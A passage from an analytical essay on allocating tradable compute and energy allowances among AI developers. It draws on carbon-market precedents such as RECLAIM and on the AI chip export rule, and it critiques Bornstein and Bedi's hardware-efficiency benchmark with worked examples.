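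Uncertainty about future prices has a similar effect when firms are cautious and cannot trade freely. A firm with few allowances invests too much in reducing its use, in case prices rise, and a firm with many invests too little. The property can also fail when a firm has market power, meaning it holds a large enough share of the allowances to influence the price.

Some firms do not try to minimise their costs. They may value allowances more highly because they already own them, or aim to use the number they were given, as some power companies seem to have done in the early years of sulphur dioxide trading. An AI developer might also avoid selling allowances because a rival could use them to build a better model. Firms can also face different regulations. Some American states made power companies give their customers any profit from selling allowances, so the companies had no reason to sell.

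The property does not hold when the number of allowances a firm receives depends on its current or recent output, because the allocation then subsidizes production.

### A test in Southern California

Regulators usually give more permits to firms that already pollute a lot, so checking whether firms with more permits pollute more isn't enough to test the property. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, found a way around this problem in RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides in the Los Angeles area that opened in 1994 with 392 facilities, most of them in manufacturing. The regulator gave away permits based on each facility's past fuel use and how easily it could cut its emissions, and issued fewer each year.

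The regulator worried that every firm would rush to buy permits at the end of the year, so it randomly assigned facilities to annual cycles starting in January or July. From January to June each year, the January group had already had its yearly cut in permits, while the July group still had the larger number from its previous cycle. Fowlie and Perloff put the difference at 13%. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the version published in 2013, puts it at 15%. If the property failed, the July group should have emitted more in those months.

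A simple comparison suggested that 10% more permits went with 4 to 5% more emissions. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the random differences in permit allocations, their two main estimates were that 10% more permits reduced emissions by 0.8% and 4.2%, but neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

This is weak evidence that allocations have no effect. Based on the standard errors, the 95% range for the first estimate is roughly −8% to +6%, which includes the simple comparison's result. The range for the second is about −10% to +1%, which excludes it. J-PAL describes the finding as "support, but not proof" of the theory.

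The experiment also tested only a small difference between facilities. A facility's cycle affected when it received its permits, but not how many it received over the life of the programme. Facilities could use permits from either cycle, and could use a year's permits at any time in that year, so a firm whose allocation fell six months before its neighbour's had little reason to change its plans. Fowlie and Perloff acknowledge that they cannot tell whether long-term allocations affected firms' investments, which is what a regulator would most want to know. They also compared whole years, but the result was too imprecise to help.

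Permits were also plentiful at first. The regulator had let each facility choose its busiest year between 1989 and 1992 as its baseline, and total emissions probably did not reach the cap until 1998 or 1999. Until then, a facility that ran short could easily find another with spare permits.

On the other hand, RECLAIM was far from an ideal market. Traders estimated brokers' fees at 1 to 3% of a trade's value, and clients repeatedly sued one of the main brokers for failing to deliver permits they had paid for. If such problems had made emissions depend strongly on allocations, the study might have detected it. So RECLAIM gives some reason to think that ordinary trading costs do not have that effect. It is much weaker evidence about a market among a handful of AI developers, such as the five companies that the sponsor of California's SB 27 expects it to cover.

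### New entrants

Under grandfathering, a new firm gets no allowances because it has no past use, so it has to buy every one. If the market worked perfectly, buying allowances would affect its decisions no more than using free ones affects an established firm's, because S gives up $1 million for every allowance it uses instead of selling. But S can raise money by selling allowances, whereas a newcomer has to find about $7.4 million before it can do the same computation. Hahn and Stavins note that when firms have trouble raising cash, the allocation can affect which ones enter or leave the market.

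RECLAIM required new firms to buy permits, though some could draw on a reserve for clean companies that created jobs. A compute regulator could also keep a reserve. In the example, a reserve of 5% of the cap would hold 9.6 allowances, enough for one newcomer the size of S, and every existing firm would receive 5% fewer. The regulator would still have to decide who qualified, and some people might set up companies just to collect allowances and sell them.

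Equal shares would make that temptation much stronger. A fourth firm would reduce everyone's share from 63.9 to 47.9 allowances, and if it were the size of S, it could sell about 40 of its allowances for around $40 million. An auction treats new and established firms alike, because they all need cash to buy allowances and none starts with free ones.

### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph proposes risk-weighted permits. Independent evaluations would set each developer's risk multiplier, and the developer would need permits equal to that multiplier times the compute it uses. Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so the ones here are invented.

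Suppose each permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP, and two developers, Hazel and Rowan, each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Without risk weighting, each would need 100 permits. Hazel has strong security and has tested its earlier models thoroughly, so its multiplier is 0.8 and it needs 80. Rowan's safeguards are weak, so its multiplier is 1.5 and it needs 150. At $500,000 a permit, Hazel pays $40 million and Rowan $75 million. If Rowan planned only this one run, it would be willing to spend up to $35 million to reach Hazel's standard.

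Risk weighting therefore changes which developers use the compute even if the market works perfectly, because safer developers pay less for each operation. Total compute also then depends on developers' safety standards as well as the number of permits. If the regulator issued 1,500 permits, developers like Rowan could use 10²⁷ FLOP in total, but if they all raised their standards to Hazel's, they could use nearly 1.9 times as much. That increase is reasonable if the runs have really become safer, but a regulator that also wanted to limit total compute would have to issue fewer permits as multipliers fell.

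The United States has weighted permits by harm before. From 1988, it ran a market in allowances for chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, and Hahn and Stavins explain that each chemical was weighted by how much ozone it could deplete. Scientists can estimate the damage from a chemical, and it is the same whichever company makes it, but an evaluator has to judge the risk from an AI training run because it depends on the developer's conduct and on abilities the model does not have yet. Christoph compares the system to banking, where banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and acknowledges that this too involves a trade-off between what regulators can measure and what firms can manipulate.

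Lifland and colleagues discuss similar difficulties with a different policy, a cap on the risk each AI company may create. They think this would be the best form of regulation if governments did it well. But companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A uniform limit on every company's compute would be harder to use this way. Lifland and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates of several independent assessors, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. A permit regulator could set multipliers this way too, which would make it harder for a company to gain by winning over a single assessor.

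The multipliers would also have to span a wide range to change the most important decisions. Lifland and colleagues want companies to have a reason to use safer methods even if they are ten times less efficient. If Rowan switched to a safer method that needed ten times the compute, it would need 800 permits at Hazel's multiplier, up from 150 now. The safer method would need a multiplier below 0.15 to save Rowan any permits, and Rowan would still have to pay for the extra chips and electricity. Multipliers like those in the example would encourage better security and testing, but not a fundamental change in how companies build AI.

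New developers might do badly under risk weighting. They have no earlier models for evaluators to examine, so a cautious regulator would probably start them on a high multiplier. A $2 million evaluation would also raise the cost of a small run by a much larger percentage than the cost of a large one.

### Quotas by country

The US government came close to rationing compute among countries in 2025. In January, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It placed few limits on 18 close allies and kept existing bans on countries such as China and Russia. Most other countries received a quota for 2025 to 2027 equal to the computing capacity of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The quota was based on combined processing speed, so a country that bought faster chips could import fewer of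 them. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and a government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The quotas therefore provide no evidence about how such a system works in practice.

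For the countries in the middle group, the rule amounted to equal shares without trading. India had the same basic quota as Malta, although it has more than 2,000 times as many people. An equal quota avoids the argument over whether to count population or existing chips because it ignores both. Since Malta could not sell its unused quota to India, the allocation would have determined who could use the chips as well as who profited from them. Within each country, the Commerce Department would generally have approved exports until the quota ran out, so a company that ordered early could have left nothing for its competitors.

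## Allocating by hardware efficiency: who gains and who loses

Bornstein and Bedi take their rule for free allowances from carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

Here O is a company's output in FLOP. B is the benchmark, the energy that the regulator treats as standard for one FLOP. C is an assistance factor, which is 1 unless the regulator wants to favour or penalise a company.

A company with energy intensity E needs O × E allowances to carry on as before. After using those, it has

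O × B × C − O × E = O × (BC − E)

allowances to spare. This is positive only if E is below BC, so only companies with better hardware than the adjusted benchmark have anything to sell. The rest must buy allowances or compute less. Without trading, a company can perform F = A/E operations, which works out as O × BC/E.

### The rule applied to L, M and S

Of the three invented firms, L and M each do 100 units of computation and S does 10. Their combined energy use is capped at 191.7. If C is 1 for every firm, a benchmark of 191.7 ÷ 210, or 0.913, makes their allowances add up to exactly the cap.

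| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances received | 91.3 | 91.3 | 9.1 |
| Allowances needed to carry on as before | 80 | 125 | 8 |
| Short or spare | 11.3 spare | 33.7 short | 1.1 spare |
| Computation possible without trading | 114.1 | 73.0 | 11.4 |

L and M now receive the same number of allowances, whereas grandfathering gave M 56% more. If the firms again trade at $1 million per allowance, L gains $14.3 million and S gains $1.4 million compared with having no cap, while M loses $26.4 million. These figures assume that O is fixed. If O depends on how much firms compute this year, they have a reason to compute more.

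Bornstein and Bedi plot cases in which a company with a large enough allocation is better off under their scheme than with no scheme, but this cannot be true of every company at once. To break even, L needs 77 allowances, which is the 74 it uses plus three to make up for the $3 million of computation it gives up. M needs 117.7 and S needs 7.7. Together the three firms need 202.4 allowances, but the cap provides only 191.7. The cap therefore costs them a combined $10.7 million, the value of the missing allowances.

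### Setting the benchmark

Carbon markets differ in how strict their benchmarks are. *Benchmark-based allocation in emissions trading systems* (Kuneman, Kardish and colleagues, 2022) compares five of them. California sets its benchmarks at 90% of a sector's average emissions per unit of product. The European Union uses the average of the most efficient 10% of installations. New Zealand and Québec use the average of all producers, and Korea uses a weighted average.

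The three firms' average intensity is 1.014, so California's method gives a benchmark of 0.913, which happens to match the cap. The European method gives roughly 0.8, the intensity of L and S. At that level, L and S receive exactly what they need and have nothing to sell, so a strict benchmark takes away the income that Bornstein and Bedi want efficient companies to earn. M is 45 allowances short, and the regulator could auction the 23.7 allowances left under the cap.

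If the regulator set the benchmark at the average of 1.014 allowances per unit of computation, it would hand out 213 allowances, more than the cap of 191.7. The EU deals with this problem through a correction factor, which cuts industrial firms' free allocations by the same percentage if they add up to too much. In an industry with a single benchmark and no auctions, such a correction means that the benchmark no longer affects how many allowances each firm gets. Whether the regulator starts from 1.014 or from 2, it has to scale the total back to 191.7, and L gets 91.3 because it does 100 of the 210 units of computation.

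Bornstein and Bedi's formula has no correction factor, so if every company doubled its computation, the regulator would issue twice as many allowances. As written, the rule is a tradable performance standard rather than a cap.

Regulators also have to decide how often to update the benchmark. Zipperer, Sato and Neuhoff, in *Benchmarks for emissions trading*, warn that updating can discourage early investment, because a firm that improves lowers the benchmark used to set its own later allocation. Suppose L cuts its energy intensity from 0.8 to 0.6, which saves it 20 allowances a year. If the regulator then resets the benchmark to 90% of the new average, the benchmark falls to 0.827 and L loses 8.6 allowances. The same improvement would save S two allowances and lose it less than 0.1 of an allowance, because S has little effect on the average.

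This is a bigger problem in AI, which has a handful of large firms, than in an industry with hundreds of plants. Zipperer and her co-authors fear that firms might even collude to avoid adopting a breakthrough technology. They suggest calculating the benchmark from a larger pool that includes plants in other regions, or waiting to update it until a sizeable share of plants have adopted the new technology.

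### What the assistance factor is for

In carbon markets, assistance factors mostly protect industries that might otherwise move abroad. Kuneman and colleagues report that New Zealand gave industries 90% of their full allocation if their risk of leaving was high and 60% if it was moderate. California designed three tiers but gave all of them 100%, because of state legislation and continuing worries about leakage.

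Bornstein and Bedi would also let the regulator raise C for a company that runs on hydropower and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules last year or behaved like a monopolist. Some correction for clean power does seem necessary, because their allowances count energy rather than emissions. Without it, a data centre running on hydropower would need as many allowances as one using the same amount of energy from coal.

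But small changes in the factor C can change who gains and who loses. L stops having allowances to spare once its factor falls below 0.88, and M stops being short once its factor rises above 1.37. New Zealand's factors apply to whole industries, so no single firm can do much to change its own. If the regulator instead set a factor for each company, for reasons as debatable as "monopolistic actions", every large AI company would have a reason to lobby for a higher one.

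### FLOP as a measure of output

Kuneman and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of benchmark. A product benchmark sets the emissions allowed per tonne of a product such as steel, and rewards any method of making it with fewer emissions. An energy benchmark sets the emissions allowed per unit of fuel or heat a factory uses. It does not reward a process that needs less heat, so regulators mostly keep it as a fallback for industries whose products are hard to compare.

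A benchmark per FLOP resembles the second kind, because customers want answers rather than operations. Suppose L finds an algorithm that answers the same queries with half the FLOP. It then needs 40 allowances, but once O catches up, its allocation falls from 91.3 to 45.6 and its surplus halves. If the regulator had measured output in queries, L would have kept its 91.3 allowances and had 51.3 to sell.

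This is hard to reconcile with Bornstein and Bedi's admiration for DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made up for inferior chips with models that needed less compute. Under their rule, a company in that position would have to buy allowances. Its models would reduce the number it had to buy, but it could not earn a surplus while its chips used more energy per FLOP than the benchmark.

A benchmark per query would also have problems, because one query may need a one-sentence reply and another may take an AI agent hours. The regulator would need many benchmarks to keep firms from favouring short, easy queries.

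### Counting efficiency twice

A regulator that wanted to push harder for efficient hardware could multiply each firm's output by its FLOP per joule before sharing out the allowances. The formula would then be A = K × O/E, with K set so that the allowances add up to the cap.

| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances received | 110.2 | 70.5 | 11.0 |
| Computation possible without trading | 137.7 | 56.4 | 13.8 |
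| Gain or loss with trading at $1 million | gains $33.2m | loses $47.1m | gains $3.3m |

This version rewards efficiency twice, because an efficient firm receives more allowances and also gets more computation from each one. Permitted computation becomes K × O/E². L's chips are 1.56 times as efficient as M's. If the two firms have the same output, L may do 1.56 times as much computation as M under the benchmark and 2.44 times as much under the weighted rule.

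The extra reward seems to serve no purpose. Under the ordinary benchmark, M would already save 45 allowances a year by switching to L's chips, which is the full value of the energy saved. Under the weighted rule, its allocation would also rise by 20.8 allowances, all taken from L and S. M might then pay to replace chips even when the energy saved was not worth the price of the new ones.

### Whether small firms gain

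In the example, S earns money by selling spare allowances, as Bornstein and Bedi hope small companies will, but L earns ten times as much. The surplus is O × (BC − E), so for firms with equally efficient hardware, it is proportional to output. L and S both gain $143,000 per unit of computation, while a small firm with M's hardware would lose $264,000 per unit.

The rule therefore favours efficient firms, whatever their size. S could gain on L only if its hardware were better than L's. The money might still matter more to S if S had trouble borrowing, but it amounts to less than 3% of what S's computation was worth before the cap. To give S as many spare allowances as L, the regulator would have to set S's assistance factor at about 2.1, which would subsidise S for being small rather than reward it for efficiency.

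Fast-growing firms could do much worse. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that the regulator could measure output as the EU does, by averaging the previous two years. If S's output has been growing 2.5-fold a year and it does 10 units now, it did 4 last year and 1.6 the year before. The average is 2.8 units, so at a benchmark of 0.913 S receives 2.6 allowances. It needs 8, so it has to buy about two-thirds of its allowances even though its hardware is better than the benchmark. Using current output, as California does, would solve this, but the regulator would then have to adjust everyone's allocation during the year to stay within the cap.

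### Who has efficient hardware in 2026

Newer chips are much more efficient than older ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group, reports that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. Epoch AI gives a general rate of about 40% a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its newest design, Rubin, has 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. These figures are mostly manufacturers' ratings, and measured efficiency may be lower.

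The companies with the most efficient fleets are often those that have bought the most chips recently. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a company's purchases have grown at that rate, about 60% of its computing power is less than a year old. A company that bought its chips in 2022 and then ran out of money has no chips that new.

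Chip design also seems to matter, based on estimates for three large data centres in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Data centre | Chip owner | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 |
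| Horinger | Huawei | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |

The last column is computing capacity divided by power. Epoch AI calculated the capacity and power for New Carlisle and Horinger partly from what it knows about the chips' efficiency, so the figures are not independent measurements.

The gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is similar to that between L and M. If these two data centres were the whole industry, ran at full power and faced a benchmark of 90% of their average, Colossus 2 would have about 82 megawatts of allowances to spare and New Carlisle would be about 281 megawatts short. Amazon would be paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and both are established companies.

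#### Large companies and their own chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had around a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, with almost 4 million of that coming from its own chips, called TPUs.

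Companies can save energy by designing chips for their own work. In Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the most efficient chip was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Custom chips are not always more efficient, however. Amazon's own chips at New Carlisle do a third less computation per megawatt than Nvidia's do at Colossus 2. Only very large companies can try designing their own chips, so a rule that rewards efficiency would increase the return on an investment that small companies cannot make.

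#### Renters and academics

Many AI companies do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented almost all of them. Anthropic rents chips at both New Carlisle and Colossus 2. If the regulator gave allowances to chip users, Anthropic would be short at one site and have a surplus at the other. If it gave them to chip owners, most of the free allowances would go to five cloud and internet companies, which could keep the proceeds or pass them on through lower rents.

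A start-up that rents from the same cloud as its larger rivals can use the same chips, and so have the same energy intensity. That is better than being stuck with old hardware, but it gives the start-up no efficiency advantage over those rivals that it could sell as spare allowances. Where the newest chips are scarce, a cloud company may well offer them first to customers who rent hundreds of thousands of them.

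A university too small for the scheme to cover would not have to buy allowances for an old cluster of A100s, but it may pay more if it rents compute from a covered company.

#### Chinese developers

Chinese developers would do badly under a benchmark set by American hardware. American export controls keep them from buying the best chips, and the domestic alternatives use more energy for the same computation. Tom's Hardware described Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, as about 2.3 times less efficient than a comparable Nvidia system. The Huawei system makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, and draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's.

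At the benchmark calculated for the two American data centres, Horinger would receive allowances for 75 of the 170 megawatts it uses. Epoch AI's projections imply that the efficiency gap will widen by early 2028, as Horinger falls to about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle rises to about 900.

How much this matters depends on how much computing Chinese firms do on such chips. Epoch AI found that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts the share at about an eighth. A firm with smuggled Nvidia chips would look less efficient than it was, because it would probably hide them from inspectors.

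None of this would arise in a purely American scheme, but in an international one China could fairly object that the country setting the standard was also preventing Chinese firms from meeting it. China would probably ask for a separate benchmark for domestic chips, and its own carbon market provides a precedent. In 2022, that market allowed large conventional coal plants 0.877 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and smaller, less efficient ones 0.979. Kuneman and colleagues warn that separate benchmarks of this kind subsidise the dirtier technology and weaken the reason to switch. If export controls prevent firms from switching, however, a common benchmark only raises their costs.

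### Whether a falling benchmark reduces computation

The total number of FLOP need not fall as companies become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi argue that it will, because the benchmark will fall each year, but in their own formulas permitted computation (F) is O × C × B/E. If better chips cut both B and E by a fifth, B/E and F stay the same, because companies receive a fifth fewer allowances but also need a fifth fewer for the same computation.

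What matters is how far the benchmark is below the companies' current intensity. Suppose that all companies have the same hardware, that its efficiency improves by 30% a year, and that O is the previous year's computation. Starting from 100 units, the most they could compute is:

| Benchmark | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| This year's average intensity | 100 | 100 |
| 90% of this year's average | 90 | 73 |
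| Last year's average intensity | 130 | 220 |
| 90% of last year's average | 117 | 160 |

The benchmark falls at the same rate in all four rows. Computation shrinks only in the second row, because of the 90%. The bottom two rows are more realistic, since a regulator can calculate an average only after firms report their data. A one-year delay turns a 10% yearly cut into 17% growth.

Longer delays would be worse. The EU updates its benchmarks every five years and, as of 2022, cut them by 0.2% to 1.6% a year between updates. At the fastest rate, a benchmark would fall by about 8% in five years while the energy needed per FLOP fell by 73%. Companies could then do 3.4 times as much computation for the same O, so rules that worked for cement and steel would hardly restrain them.

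Bornstein and Bedi also prove, without using the benchmark, that a company computes less under their scheme than without it. In their model, the company computes less because each operation costs it b for the allowance as well as a for electricity and other running costs. Better hardware reduces both a and b. If both halve and k, which describes how quickly performance improves with computation, is 1, the company computes 41% more. To reduce computation while efficiency improves by 30% a year, the regulator would have to cut the total number of allowances by more than 23% a year.

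### Scrapping chips that still work

A binding energy cap gives owners a reason to switch off old chips, even without an efficiency benchmark. An old chip that draws one kilowatt might earn $2 an hour. At $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs 8 cents an hour, so without a cap the owner would keep running it alongside any new ones. Under a cap, an owner with no spare allowances has to choose between the old chip and a new one. A new chip that does three times as much computation on the same power would earn $6 an hour if the price of computation stayed the same. The extra $4 an hour comes to $35,000 a year, about what an H100 cost at its release, so replacing the old chip would pay for itself in roughly a year.

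Without such a rule, firms use chips for years. Epoch AI found that developers were still training leading models on a typical top chip 3.9 years after its release, and chips stay in wide use after that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes their exact lifetimes as controversial and doesn't track retirements.

Replacing chips early has an environmental downside, because making new ones causes emissions before they are used. Bornstein and Bedi cite research finding that manufacturing and data-centre construction account for 20 to 30% of the lifetime emissions of AI hardware. If the share is 25% and the hardware lasts six years, manufacturing and construction cause the same emissions as two years of operation.

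Suppose a company replaces its chips with new ones that do the same work with a third of the energy and cause as much pollution to make as the old ones did. The energy savings would offset the pollution from manufacturing in three years. If the new chips were only one year more advanced than the old ones, this would take almost nine years, which is longer than the chips would last. Both estimates are probably too high, because the company would need fewer of the faster chips and could keep its buildings.

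But those estimates assume the company uses the new chips to do the same work. Under a binding energy cap, companies use the energy they save to compute more, or sell the allowances to another company that does. Electricity use stays at the cap, so making the replacement chips adds to total emissions. The cap does not count these manufacturing emissions, and many occur in other countries because nearly all leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. A regulator concerned mainly with emissions could lower the cap to compensate, or charge companies for the manufacturing emissions of each new chip they buy.

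Companies might also sell their old chips instead of scrapping them. Universities and small firms below the size threshold need no allowances, so an old chip would be worth more to them than to a covered company, and they could buy it cheaply. Academics might gain more from this than from any trade in allowances. However, the old chips would still use electricity, which the cap would no longer cover.

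## How firms change their computing under an efficiency-based rule

An allowance scheme would affect how much firms compute as well as which chips they use. Under the rule Bornstein and Bedi recommend, a firm's allowances rise with its computing, and firms with efficient hardware would compute more than they would without a scheme. Bornstein and Bedi also prove that every firm would compute less under a scheme, but that proof assumes that a firm's allowances do not depend on what it does.

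### The model of a single firm

Recall that in Bornstein and Bedi's model, a firm that performs x operations a year has an error of x⁻ᵏ and pays running costs of a for each operation. Without a scheme, the firm maximises

u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

An extra operation reduces the error by about k × x^−(k + 1) and costs a. The firm stops computing where the two are equal, which gives

x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k + 1))

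With k = 1 and a = 0.01, this comes to 10. The units are arbitrary.

Under the scheme, the firm's allowances permit F operations. It sells y of these permits at a price of b each, or buys some if y is negative:

u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by, where x + y ≤ F

Since permits are worth money, the firm sells every one it does not use, so y = F − x. Substituting this gives

u = −x⁻ᵏ − (a + b)x + bF

The last term is a sum the firm cannot change, so this is the same as the first problem except that each operation now costs a + b instead of a. The best choice is therefore (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)). If b is also 0.01, the firm's computing falls from 10 to 7.07. Any positive price reduces the firm's computing, which completes the proof.

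### What the model assumes

The size of the cut depends on b, which Bornstein and Bedi choose rather than derive. They fix b at 0.01 in one chart and set it to the square root of a in another. In this example, the second choice would make b 0.1 and cut computing to 3.0.

In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits the regulator issued. Suppose a hundred identical firms each receive permits for 10 operations. None of them needs to buy any, so the price falls to zero and they all go on performing 10. To get a price of 0.01, the regulator would have to issue permits for only 7.07 operations per firm. The proof shows that firms compute less when permits are scarce, but not that the scheme would make permits scarce.

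The model also uses a single price per operation, b, for every firm, although the allowances are for power. If an allowance for one unit of energy costs p, a firm with energy intensity E should pay pE per operation, so less efficient hardware should raise its allowance costs. With a single b, a firm that bought all its allowances would save nothing on them by switching to more efficient chips, which is the switch Bornstein and Bedi want to encourage.

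The model also leaves out customers. It treats the benefit of inference as lower error, but firms do most of their inference to serve more people rather than to improve each answer. If OpenAI and a small start-up had the same a and k, they would perform the same number of operations in the model.

The most important problem is that F is fixed. Under the benchmark rule, a firm's allowances equal its output multiplied by the benchmark, so it receives more allowances for every operation it performs.

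### A tax on energy and a subsidy for computing

In *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, Fischer (2001) shows that handing out permits in proportion to output has the same effect as taxing emissions and spending the money on a subsidy for output. Applied to computing, a unit of computation uses up E allowances and earns B, if the assistance factor is 1. The firm in effect pays a tax of pE and receives a subsidy of pB, so a unit of computation costs it

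a + p(E − B)

The tax is lower for firms with better hardware, but every firm receives the same subsidy per unit. With this cost in Bornstein and Bedi's model, the firm's best choice becomes

x* = (k ÷ (a + p(E − B)))^(1/(k + 1))

A firm with less efficient hardware than the benchmark computes less than it would without the scheme, and one with more efficient hardware computes more. If a firm's hardware exactly matches the benchmark, the tax and the subsidy cancel, so it computes as much as it would without the scheme, whatever the price of allowances.

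Fischer compares this with an ordinary tax or a cap with fixed allocations. If the regulator aims for the same emissions per unit of output, total emissions are higher because output is higher. If it aims for the same total emissions, firms must cut their emissions per unit further, which costs more and raises the price of a permit.

Politicians have often liked such rules anyway. Fowlie (2010), in *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits*, calls them "something of a Goldilocks solution", because they compensate an industry for its costs without overcompensating it. But when a subsidised industry makes smaller cuts, others under the same cap have to make larger ones. In her model of an industry without unregulated competitors, the resulting loss rises with the square of the permit price.

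Basing allowances on past output instead of current output weakens the subsidy but does not remove it. Suppose the regulator averages a firm's output over the previous two years, as Bornstein and Bedi suggest. A unit of computation this year counts as half a unit in each of the next two years. If the firm discounts future income by 10% a year and allowance prices stay the same, it still gets 87% of the subsidy. If the benchmark also falls by 23% a year, as it would if hardware became 30% more efficient each year, the firm gets 59%.

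### Two firms with different hardware

In a made-up example where the market determines the price, Elm's hardware uses 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation and Oak's uses 1.25. Both firms have k = 1 and a = 0.01, so each does 10 units of computation without a scheme. The regulator sets a benchmark of 1 and bases allowances on current computing.

Elm has 0.2 allowances to spare for each unit it computes, and Oak is 0.25 short. For Elm's allowance sales to match Oak's purchases, Elm has to do 1.25 times as much computing as Oak. That happens at an allowance price of 0.01, which lowers Elm's cost per unit to 0.008 and raises Oak's to 0.0125. The table also shows a stricter benchmark and a cap with fixed allocations that saves as much energy as the benchmark of 1.

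| | No scheme | Benchmark of 1 | Benchmark of 0.9 | Fixed allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm's computation | 10 | 11.18 | 18.71 | 9.86 |
| Oak's computation | 10 | 8.94 | 5.35 | 9.79 |
| Total computation | 20 | 20.12 | 24.05 | 19.65 |
| Total energy | 20.5 | 20.12 | 21.65 | 20.12 |
| Allowance price | – | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.00035 |

With a benchmark of 1, energy use falls by 1.8% but total computation rises by 0.6%. The benchmark saves energy by moving more than a tenth of Oak's computing to Elm's better hardware. The fixed allocations save the same amount by having both firms compute about 2% less. The allowance price is more than 28 times as high under the benchmark as under the fixed allocations. Leaving aside payments between Elm and Oak, which cancel out, the benchmark also costs the firms about 38 times as much in lost performance and extra running costs.

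A stricter benchmark leads to higher energy use. At 0.9, the allowance price has to rise to 0.071 before Oak's purchases fall to what Elm can sell. Revenue from selling spare allowances then covers 71% of Elm's running costs, so Elm nearly doubles its computing, and the two firms together use 5.6% more energy than with no scheme.

Total computation in fact cannot fall under this rule, whatever the benchmark. Each firm computes until the benefit of another unit, 1/x², equals its cost, a + p(E − B). If both sides are multiplied by x and added up across all the firms, the terms containing p cancel, because every allowance that one firm sells another buys. That leaves

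sum of 1/x = a × sum of x

If the firms averaged less than 10 units, the left side would be more than 0.1 per firm and the right side less than 0.1, so the average must be at least 10. The same reasoning works for any number of firms and any value of k, if the firms have the same running costs and cannot change their hardware. Bornstein and Bedi's model, with their own allocation rule, therefore gives the opposite of their conclusion.

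In *Price and welfare effects of emission quota allocation*, Golombek, Kittelsen and Rosendahl (2011) prove a related result for firms whose fuels differ in how much they pollute. If the regulator gives more permits per unit of output while total emissions stay the same, cleaner firms expand, dirtier firms shrink and total output rises.

The assumption that firms keep their hardware is a strong one, since Oak would probably replace its chips or rent better ones before it gave up half its computing. But Elm's response does not depend on this assumption, because firms with allowances to sell have a reason to compute more as long as other firms are short of them.

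### Computing just to earn allowances

A large enough subsidy could make it profitable to run computations that nobody wants. Suppose a firm's chips use 20% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark, and an allowance covers one megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour the chips use, the firm receives 1.25 allowances and needs one, so it can sell 0.25. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, selling the spare allowances covers the electricity for useless computations once the allowance price reaches $320.

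Allowances could plausibly reach $320 per megawatt-hour. A one-kilowatt chip that earns $2 an hour earns $2,000 for each megawatt-hour it uses, so under a tight limit firms might pay far more than $320 per megawatt-hour to keep it running.

Something similar happened in the American market in lead credits, which refineries traded to meet an average of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. Fischer explains that producers could earn credits by adding a little lead to unleaded petrol, which made it count as leaded petrol with an unusually low lead content. Small companies also sprang up to generate credits by mixing leaded petrol with alcohol. Computation would be easier to produce than petrol, since a firm would not have to sell it.

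Firms with poor hardware instead have an incentive to stay out of the scheme. From 1992, Sweden taxed large boilers on their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned the money in proportion to the energy they produced. The tax initially covered only boilers that produced more than 50 gigawatt-hours a year. Fischer reports that several plants kept their boilers' output at 48 or 49 gigawatt-hours.

### When the rule is a cap

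Without a correction factor, the rule is a tradable performance standard, which doesn't limit total energy use. Suppose demand for AI rises until Elm and Oak would each do 20 units of computing without a scheme. With a benchmark of 1, the allowance price stays at 0.01, while computing and energy use double. Elm does 22.4 units of computing, Oak does 17.9, and together they use 40.2 units of energy.

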